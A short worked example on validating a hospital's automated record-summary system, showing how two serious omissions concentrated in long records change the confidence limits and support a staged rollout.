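Suppose a hospital with a 3% limit tests 300 summaries and finds two serious omissions. The upper limit for the true rate is about 2.1%, so the system passes. But if both omissions were in summaries of the 20 longest records, the upper limit would be 28% for long records and about 1.1% for the other 280. The hospital could reasonably start with short stays and test many more long records before using the system for those patients.
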